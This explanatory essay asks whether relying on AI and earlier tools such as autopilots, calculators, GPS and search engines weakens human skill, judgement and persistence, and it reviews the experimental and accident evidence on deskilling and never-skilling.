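# Does handing hard thinking to AI weaken human judgement and willpower over time?

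## What the worry says and how it can be tested

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work a task needs. A student with a hard algebra problem due in the morning could struggle with it for forty minutes, or she could type it into ChatGPT and copy out a worked solution within seconds. Doing this once probably does her no harm. The worry is about the student who does it every week for years, and the doctor, programmer or manager who does the equivalent at work.

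Offloading comes in degrees. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review by four psychologists, describes a student much like this one. She might submit the chatbot's answer unread, check it first, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only how to begin. Having the AI produce the answer or the text is delegating use, while asking it for hints or explanations and doing the work oneself is explanatory use. Researchers often call these "automation" and "augmentation".

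People offloaded mental work long before chatbots. Pillay (2026), writing in TIME, points out that older tools each took over one process: notebooks held memories, calculators did sums, maps handled navigation. A chatbot can also summarise, come up with ideas and make decisions, so people can delegate far more of their thinking.

### A chain of four claims

The worry is really several claims, each leading to the next:

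1. When a machine offers to do the hard thinking, people do less of it.
2. With less practice, they can do less on their own.
3. Knowing less, they judge the machine's answers less well.
4. Used to quick answers, they tolerate effort less, and so they delegate more.

The last claim feeds back into the first, and Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) call this a potential "cognitive debt cycle" in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, and those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and less critical thinking in their coursework. The survey cannot show whether AI use lowered the students' engagement or whether less engaged students were more likely to use AI.

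The claim about practice is the best supported, because people acquire and keep skills by practising them. Cash and colleagues think that handing the practice to AI will "almost certainly" compromise learning. They limit this claim to learned skills, such as algebra and flying, as distinct from the basic abilities that all skills draw on, such as working memory and selective attention. Decades of attempts to train basic abilities have mostly improved people at the trained task and little else. If practice barely improves these abilities, disuse may barely weaken them. The student could therefore lose her algebra without becoming less intelligent, although Cash and colleagues leave open what years of offloading might do, especially in early childhood.

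The next link concerns discernment, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and true claims from false ones, without help. Software engineering students interviewed and surveyed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described how it might fail. One student handed over most completely the parts of a project they knew least about, and then could not tell whether the AI was on the right track. Another explained why a whole team trusted the AI: "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". These recollections from a few students make the link plausible, but how often it occurs is unknown.

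*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots lower people's tolerance of effort by teaching them to expect immediate answers and so depriving them of the experience of working through difficulty. Stress may also contribute. A student quoted in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) said that people under pressure who see no other option easily slip into using AI casually.

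Any one of these four claims can be false while the others are true. An adult who has forgotten long division may still notice that a total is absurd, and a person may grow impatient with effort without losing any skills. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 24 percent chance.

### Four distinctions that public debate blurs

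Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, separate performance, which is what people do during a task with whatever support they have, from learning, which is a lasting change that they can carry to new problems alone. A student who crams the night before an exam can perform well but learn little. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes the same distinction in symbols. *Y* is the output of a task done with AI, *K₀* is a person's unassisted capability before a period of AI use, and *K₁* is that capability afterwards. The worry is about the change, *ΔK = K₁ − K₀*. AI companies' records of millions of conversations contain *Y* but not *K₀* or *K₁*, so collecting more of them cannot show whether AI use weakens people's abilities.

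**Losing a skill and never gaining it.** Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, because a machine now does the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill, because a machine did the practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning the machine's errors as if they were knowledge. Deskilling is usually partial and gradual. *AI as Teammate* (2026) explains that in medical training it is also easier to detect than never-skilling, because earlier assessments showed competence and a decline stands out. Restoring the lost practice is then at least a clear remedy. A trainee who never became competent has no earlier record of competence, so only a comparison with trainees who learned without the machine can reveal the gap.

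**Being unable and being unwilling.** A pupil who leaves a question blank may not know the method, or may know it and not care to try, but the mark is zero in both cases. Willpower, or self-control, is the capacity to choose a larger later benefit over an easier immediate one, or to keep up unpleasant effort. Experiments usually measure something narrower. One such measure is persistence, which is how long a person works on a hard task on one occasion before giving up. Researchers can measure it by counting the questions people skip. Another is delay of gratification, which is waiting for a larger reward when a smaller one is available now. The marshmallow test measures this in young children.

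**Short-term and long-term effects.** Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more often just after using an AI for roughly ten minutes. They may have needed time to readjust after losing a tool halfway through a job, and the effect may have been gone by evening. It may also build up with daily use, but a one-session experiment cannot test for that.

### What a good test needs

A good test compares people who used the tool with similar people who did the same task without it. Heavy chatbot users might reason worse than light users, but they may also be younger, busier or weaker students to begin with. When groups differ in something besides the tool, which is called confounding, researchers cannot isolate the tool's effect. Random assignment deals with this because chance spreads such differences over both groups.

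The next requirement is to test people after taking the tool away, since the worry is about how they perform without it. The last is a second unaided test after a delay, because an early advantage can fade. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), students who used ChatGPT or Google at first did better on tasks of knowing and understanding than students who used an electronic textbook, but three weeks later that advantage had disappeared.

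*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) meets all three requirements. Its 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. In each time slot, a random draw decided which of two computer rooms could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and another about a week later. On the first test, students without AI got 56.3 percent right and those with AI scored 7.2 points higher. On the second, students without AI got 50.0 percent right and the AI group's lead was 3.9 points.

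AI helped on average in this experiment, which is the opposite of what the worry predicts. But more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but a gap as large as the one there would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI made no difference. How students used AI also seemed to matter, since those who had it write for them lost their essay advantage within the week. However, they made up only 9 percent of the AI users, fewer than ten people, and they chose to work that way rather than being assigned to it.

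### Invented scores, and what 0.2 SD means

Suppose a school randomly assigns half its pupils to practise algebra alone and half to practise with a chatbot that supplies answers. The scores below are invented and are out of 100.

| Group | Practice problems | Unaided test, next day | Unaided test, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised alone | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Practised with a chatbot | 85 | 50 | 46 |

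The chatbot's users did worse than the comparison group on both unaided tests, though their practice scores alone would have supported buying it for everyone. Their score fell from 85 to 50 overnight, but most of that drop came from losing the tool. The harm to learning is the gap between their 50 and the comparison group's 58.

Real scores have shown something like this pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students' results on mathematical word problems it could solve fell in supervised settings but appeared to rise in unsupervised ones. The study did not use random assignment, so the case for blaming AI rests on the timing and the difference between settings.

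To compare studies that use different tests, researchers divide the gap between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores in a group are. If the SD in the invented school is 20 points, the gap after a month is (46 − 50) / 20 = −0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user would score at about the 42nd percentile of the pupils who practised alone, or two to three places below the middle of a class of thirty. If one pupil were drawn at random from each group, the chatbot user would have the lower score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot made no difference, so a teacher could not spot the effect in a single child.

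Whether 0.2 SD is a small effect depends on what it is compared with. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, he based those cut-offs on social psychology experiments done mostly on American students more than fifty years ago. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) argues that effects that look small by Cohen's standard are large next to what most programmes in real schools achieve. The median effect across the 747 randomised trials it covers was 0.10 SD. *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019) illustrates an effect of 0.13 SD as about 0.22 years of extra learning, or roughly the gain from cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15.

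Contractor and Reyes found gains of 0.28 SD on the first test and 0.21 SD a week later. The advantage in points fell by nearly half, but the SD figure fell by only a quarter because scores on the second test were less spread out. Contractor and Reyes also calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments on AI and learning. Yan and colleagues discuss a review of 69 studies that reported a gain of 0.7, seven times Kraft's median, and think this gain probably reflects success on the task at hand more than learning.

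### Where researchers stand

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that deskilling is an overlooked risk of AI. They searched titles and abstracts from the leading AI conferences and found that, of about 18,000 papers in 2025, 10 were on threats to cognition and mental health and none were on deskilling. They attribute this neglect partly to the difficulty of spotting gradual harm and the lack of any commercial reason to look for it, and they want assistants that sometimes make users think before answering. Their count shows that AI researchers have neglected the subject, but it doesn't measure the size of the harm, and it leaves out psychology, education and medical journals, where much of the relevant work appears. For evidence of harm they rely on surveys, small experiments and a study in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths in the bowel after a period of using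 it.

Others expect AI to do little damage, as was mostly true of earlier tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets out this case without fully adopting it, noting that calculators did not ruin pupils' arithmetic and that older adults who use technology more have a lower risk of cognitive impairment. People who hold this view also think critics exaggerate how much people delegate. Transformer's commentary *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* cites a large analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which people mostly sought information and advice, and wanted their writing edited more often than written from scratch. It also reports that requests to Anthropic's Claude lean further towards full delegation. Margondai and colleagues give the best reason to doubt the comparison with older tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to compose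 their own thoughts, whereas a chatbot can do the composing. They regard that argument as a hypothesis with early and weak support.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, is more cautious. It treats declining skill as one possible threat to human autonomy, calls research on the link between AI use and critical thinking "nascent", and stresses how hard it is to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. Liu and colleagues' experiments, published after the report, also followed people for minutes, not years. Fan similarly concludes that no claim about whole populations is warranted in either direction, because the studies that can identify cause and effect are small and those with millions of users do not measure unaided ability. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about schools,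 where children's early use of AI may influence how their skills and habits develop.

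## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot, so they are a good test of whether people lose a skill when a machine takes it over. Aviation also has a long record of experts handing skilled work to machines.

### Bainbridge's argument

The usual starting point is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from cockpits.

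Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can. That leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated system does not maintain the skills needed to take over from it. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-judged adjustments, whereas a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Since this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned under manual control, and that later operators would never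 acquire them, a problem known as never-skilling.

An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more than ordinary skill, because something has already gone wrong. They also need an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone responding to an alarm can't do.

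Monitoring is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. As automation improves, operators intervene less often and get less practice. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

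Some workers do not welcome automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to workers for their status and for their confidence that they could cope.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements, but it leads to a prediction that researchers can test on pilots. Pilots who fly by hand less should be worse at it, and their thinking should also suffer.

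### Flying by hand

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline in a full-motion simulator. They flew with one engine out and without autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Each pilot flew an approach on instruments, found the cloud too low to land, and had to climb away. An examiner judged that 78 percent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that 22 percent were merely tolerable, although all of them had just passed their annual licence check.

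Recent practice predicted how well a pilot flew, but total flying hours did not. Pilots had flown between none and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, three on average, and those who had flown more held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation was −0.44 after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed control. Pilots with more recent practice also moved the controls less, like Bainbridge's experienced operator. Years on older, less automated airliners made pilots' control movements somewhat smoother but did not improve their control of speed or flight path.

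Ebbatson tested 74 measures of flying for links with recent practice and found 12, while chance alone would produce about four. The larger problem is that pilots partly choose how often to switch the autopilot off, and better pilots may do so more often.

Route assignments partly avoid this problem, because long-haul pilots land rarely whether or not they like hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the details of the same experiment. Short-haul pilots on the Airbus A320 had made about 16 landings in the past month, and long-haul pilots on the larger A340 had made two to four. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further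 from the ideal path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or years since flight school. Age is an unlikely explanation, since the long-haul first officers were on average seven years younger than the short-haul captains.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The airline assigned pilots to the experiment instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been unusually good.

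The A340 weighs over four times as much as the A320, so the aircraft itself may explain part of the difference, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Both fleets also have an autopilot, and long-haul pilots get little practice partly because their flights are long. The results therefore show that disuse erodes hand-flying, but not how much of the disuse the autopilot causes. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, summarised by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about automation. In it, pilots accustomed to automation deviated further from the ideal path than pilots who were not.

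### Keeping track and finding faults

Flying without automation also takes mental skill, because pilots must know where they are, what comes next and whether their instruments are right. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both hand control and these mental skills in the same 16 volunteers, who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

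The pilots first flew by hand, with and without the flight director, while the flight management computer still supplied the route. The researchers then took that computer away, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts. Finally, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults without telling the pilots. The table gives some of the results.

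| Task without the usual automation | Went wrong |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, by hand, without the flight director | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Stay within 300 feet of the assigned altitude, same conditions | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Find the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
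| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 pilots |
| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 pilots |

The pilots had mostly kept their hand control and their habit of scanning the instruments, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The one weak spot was the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

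Navigation was much worse, and only one pilot got through it without a serious error. Most could still work the radio equipment, so they had not forgotten the procedure. They went wrong because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next. Casner told the news service Inside Science that building and updating the mental picture this requires is "flat-out intellectual work".

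The finding that hand control survived and the erosion in the European studies can both be true, because the researchers set different thresholds. Casner and colleagues counted a departure from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations. A pilot's flying can therefore become less precise and still stay within Casner's limit.

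About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent when pilots flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer works and lose them if their minds wander. Another possible explanation is that weaker pilots' minds wander more. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

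The study has no comparison group and no record of how well these pilots navigated before their years of automated flying (*K₀* in Fan's notation). All 16 reported considerable early training in radio navigation and none still practised it, so loss through disuse is the most likely explanation. An experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971), which Casner and colleagues describe, supports this explanation. They trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills were largely intact, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

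### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Critics of automation cite this accident more than almost any other. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, describes the sequence of events in its *Final Report* (2012).

The captain left the cockpit at about 02:02, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 02:10:05 the speed readings became incorrect, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a fallback mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The copilots now had to fly by hand at cruising height, at night, without reliable speed readings.

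The copilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path, and they did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The copilot who was not flying noticed the deviation late, and the one who was flying corrected it too little. Neither recognised the approaching stall. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the readings failed. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began.

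Poor handling started the loss of control, but most of the causes the BEA listed were failures to notice or diagnose something, which Casner's pilots also did badly. One of the faults in that experiment was a blocked pitot system, as on Air France 447. All but one of the 16 pilots followed the false speed readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more. Most lowered the nose at the first warning, as a pilot should. Since these pilots struggled even in a simulator, with no lives at stake, the Air France crew were probably not just unusually bad pilots.

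*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats skill degradation as a key factor in the crash, and cites the BEA's finding that one contributing cause was "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". But that finding suggests that a gap in the training syllabus kept the crew from ever learning the skill (never-skilling), not that they lost it (deskilling). To establish deskilling, investigators would need evidence that these pilots could once have handled such an event.

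The BEA also looked well beyond the pilots' skill, analysing the cockpit's message display, the behaviour of the flight directors, the stall warning, the realism of simulators and the authorities' oversight of the airline. Its 41 recommendations covered cockpit design, certification and training, and Air France afterwards changed its equipment, maintenance and crew training. The accident is strong evidence for Bainbridge's point that people must take over at the worst moment and with a poor understanding of what is happening, but much weaker evidence that years on autopilot had worn away the crew's abilities.

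### The gains from automation and the rules on hand-flying

Automation has also made flying safer. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) explains that hand-flying demands continuous attention, which made mental fatigue a threat on longer flights, and that autopilots reduced it. Bainbridge herself cited a study in which pilots in a complex cockpit simulator controlled the aircraft better with an autopilot than without. In another study, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think.

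These benefits are easy to overlook because accident reports cover takeovers from the autopilot that crews mishandled, but not accidents that automation prevented. The reports alone therefore can't show the net effect of automation. Accordingly, the researchers who measured the loss of skill propose more practice and better monitoring, and none of them proposes giving up the autopilot.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation for medicine, recounts that a senior pilot called colleagues who had come to depend on automation "children of the magenta line". The magenta line shows the computed route on a pilot's display. It took decades of accident investigations for policymakers and manufacturers to accept that safety also required investment in people.

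In 1996, a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation. In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to improve their pilots' hand-flying. Its main current guidance is the advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), in which the agency makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on ordinary flights. The circular is not legally binding.

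Practising hand-flying on ordinary flights also carries a risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach by hand into East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They switched the flight director off and carried on, but the pilot could not steady the aircraft, the speed fell too far, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate hand-flying as a significant factor. Pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because hand-flying adds to their workload and the chance of error, but avoiding it lets the skill decay.

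*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites research that describes a vicious circle in which pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence, so they prefer the automation and lose more skill. The "cognitive debt cycle" is similar, but it involves a loss of patience rather than confidence.

Leaving pilots to judge how much practice they need would be risky. Gillen (2010) reported in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, these pilots also overrated their own flying. But 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their hand-flying worse, so many do notice a decline.

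### How fast the skill fades and returns

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* fits a curve to an earlier review of 53 studies of people who stopped using a skill. The average loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 SD after a year, enough to put a typical person at around the 8th percentile of people fresh from training. The curve is

loss after *t* days = *A*(1 − e^(−*mt*)),

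where *A* is the loss that eventually results from disuse and *m* sets how fast it arrives. Half the eventual loss arrives after about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. After a month without practice, a cognitive skill would therefore have suffered about 35 percent of its eventual loss and a physical skill about 18 percent.

These figures describe people who stopped practising completely. Pilots who supervise an autopilot still get some practice, so their skills probably fade more slowly, but long gaps still look unwise. Casner and colleagues note that US rules let pilots go six months without flying before they lose the right to fly on instruments. Going by the curve, about 93 percent of the eventual cognitive loss would have occurred by then. Airlines ask for more than this minimum. The pilots in the 2014 study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had four simulator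 sessions a year, but the long-haul captains' last two sessions had concentrated on operational decisions, while the first officers were said to have practised hand-flying.

Much less is known about recovery, because none of these studies gave rusty pilots a course of practice and measured how long they took to regain their former standard. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Ebbatson, whose pilots differed by only a handful of hand-flown approaches a month. If those approaches caused the better speed control, a modest amount of regular practice makes a large difference, and pilots cannot rely on skill from earlier in their careers. An airline could test this by randomly assigning some of its long-haul pilots to a few extra hand-flown approaches each month in a simulator, then comparing the two groups after three months.

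Repetition may not be enough for the mental skills. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the three faults no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had earlier pointed out that trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general strategies and give operators experience of unlikely events.

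Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots check the automation's work more actively, which would exercise their navigation on every flight at little cost. They doubt whether people can learn to do this reliably, because attention drifts when a system almost never fails. Haslbeck and Hoermann instead suggest having long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes. Medical authors who fear that AI will weaken doctors' skills, including their ability to detect disease, now recommend similar measures. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) urges surgeons to keep practising without AI and to have their unaided competence tested periodically.

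## Writing, calculators, satellite navigation and search engines

Nearly everyone has handed some mental work to a tool. People who doubt that AI will weaken our thinking often point out that the same fear about earlier tools usually proved false. Their argument is stronger for thinking in general than for the particular skill a tool replaces.

### Writing and memory

The best-known early version of the worry is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers a king the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories. They will also read widely without a teacher and seem to know a lot while knowing little. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, quote the phrase "appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". The king expects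 writing to weaken memory, which is a skill, and also discernment, because such readers can't tell what they know from what they have merely read.

Nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing spread. The king was probably right that people would lose something, since poets in cultures without writing could perform very long works from memory and few literate people now try. In return, people gained records that outlive their authors, and they could compare two accounts side by side or work through an argument too long to hold in the head. Margondai and colleagues note that hardly anyone thinks literacy has diminished human thought. The king's second complaint is harder to dismiss, since people do quote books they have not understood, but readers still have to do the work of understanding a book themselves.

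Modern experiments have found a small loss of this kind. Lurie and colleagues showed 38 students 45 artworks on a computer screen. The students photographed some with a tablet and others with their own phones, and only looked at the rest. Twenty minutes later they had to pick each artwork out from two similar ones. They got 78 percent right for the works they had only looked at, 65 percent for those they had photographed with the tablet and 63 percent for those on their phones. In a second experiment, they got 54 percent right for works captured in screenshots and 63 percent for works they had photographed, although pressing a few keys is less distracting than aiming a camera.

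Distraction is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. People may rely on the device to remember for them, or they may pay less attention once they feel they have captured something. An earlier experiment favours the second explanation, because taking photographs impaired memory even when people deleted them at once. However, students in these experiments never got to look at their pictures again, which is the main reason people take them.

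### Calculators

A 1987 Los Angeles Times article, *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, described parents and teachers who feared that children would depend on calculators and never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Between 20 and 50 percent of American elementary classes already used them to some extent, and the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wanted them in every mathematics class from first grade up.

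Researchers have tested this fear unusually thoroughly for calculators. In 2016 Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted more than 120 studies comparing pupils who used calculators with pupils who did not but who had followed the same mathematics curriculum. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington pooled 54 in 2003.

Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, when children are nine or ten. In that grade, sustained use appeared to hold back basic skills.

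Ellington's review found that pupils' calculation and problem-solving improved when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When they had calculators only in lessons, the results were mixed, though she found no harm. Only the second comparison measured unaided skill, so the clearest gains partly reflect what pupils could do with a calculator. She also found too little research on whether pupils retained their skills after the lessons ended.

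The two reviews are not fully independent. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, first pooled 53 studies for a doctorate that Dessart supervised, using methods modelled on Hembree's. But Brookings lists a third review, from 1997, that broadly agrees with their reassuring conclusion.

The larger limitation is the age of the pupils. According to Brookings, fewer than 20 percent of the studies in Ellington's 2003 review, at most ten, included children in fourth grade or below, when schools teach basic arithmetic. Most of the evidence therefore comes from pupils who could already do by hand what the calculator did for them. In *The Calculator Question*, Cavanagh (2008) reports a Vanderbilt University study of younger children. Whether calculators helped them or made no difference depended on how well they already knew their multiplication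 facts.

Tes, a magazine for teachers, later reported on a review of international research which concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic. The reviewers still advised against daily use in primary school and favoured freer use in secondary school. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, says in *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* that calculators help as long as teachers also teach mental methods. So the fear of 1987 was mostly wrong about calculators as schools used them, alongside arithmetic practice. The studies do not show what would have happened without that practice.

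### Satellite navigation

Drivers have no teacher to make them practise finding their own way, so someone who follows spoken directions every day may rarely do it. Earlier studies had shown that people who travel a route with GPS learn less about it than people who travel it unaided or with a map. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked whether regular GPS use also weakens the ability to learn new places.

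Researchers tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. In one maze, the drivers learned which path in each pair held an object, with mountains, trees and pyramids visible in the background. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had memorised "left when I see the pyramids" went wrong, while a driver who had learned where each object lay among the landmarks could still find it. Learning locations from landmarks depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory for places and events.

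Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on 5 of 11 measures, including how well they mapped the maze and how many landmarks they noticed. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS hours accounted for only about 4 to 7 percent of the differences between drivers on each of these measures.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on 3 of the 11 measures. On one maze test the correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. On another part of the same test it was close to zero, at 0.05. Their scores on general tests of memory and non-verbal intelligence did not change, so any harm was confined to navigation.

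People with poor spatial memory may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this because heavy users rated their sense of direction no worse than light users did. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. Drivers who rated their sense of direction highly learned the maze faster but then did worse when the paths changed. A driver can have a weak spatial memory without knowing it, and rely on GPS for related reasons, such as a dislike of getting lost.

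How people use GPS may matter as much as how often they use it. A driver who studies the route on the screen and then drives it from memory gets some practice at navigating, while one who follows each instruction gets almost none. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that researchers have rarely studied this difference. The evidence so far makes some loss of navigation skill plausible, but the small group that was retested is not enough to establish it.

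### Search engines

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* that made the "Google effect" famous. They reported that people remembered information less well when they expected to be able to look it up later, but remembered better where to find it. They also reported that hard questions made people think of the internet.

To show this last effect, they asked students easy or hard trivia questions and then had them name the colour of words on a screen. People tend to do this more slowly when a word is already on their mind. After hard questions, the students were especially slow to name the colour of words such as "Google" and "Yahoo".

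Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 people for a 2018 project that retested 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and used out-of-date computer terms (her own 2006 list had included Altavista and Netscape). She also said they should have given people a new six-digit number to hold in mind for every word, rather than one number for a whole block.

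Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed these objections by updating the words, avoiding repetition and using a new number each time. After hard questions, his 89 participants responded to internet words in 821 milliseconds and to other words in 825. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. He also found that the original paper's main result rested on four words picked from 24. Each participant saw each of those four words only once after the hard questions, so chance could easily have produced the result.

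The finding about memory has held up better. In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) had people read trivia statements that a computer would then either save or delete. People remembered the saved statements less well if a practice round had shown them that saving worked, but not if it had shown that the computer was unreliable. Margondai and colleagues set the whole 2011 paper aside because parts of it failed to replicate. That seems too harsh, since the failures they cite concern the colour-naming experiment.

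The finding is also weak evidence about the internet in particular. As the British Psychological Society pointed out, the 2011 experiments did not use the internet, and notebooks or well-informed friends might have had the same effect. Saving information on a computer can even help memory. In other experiments, people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, presumably because the first no longer interfered.

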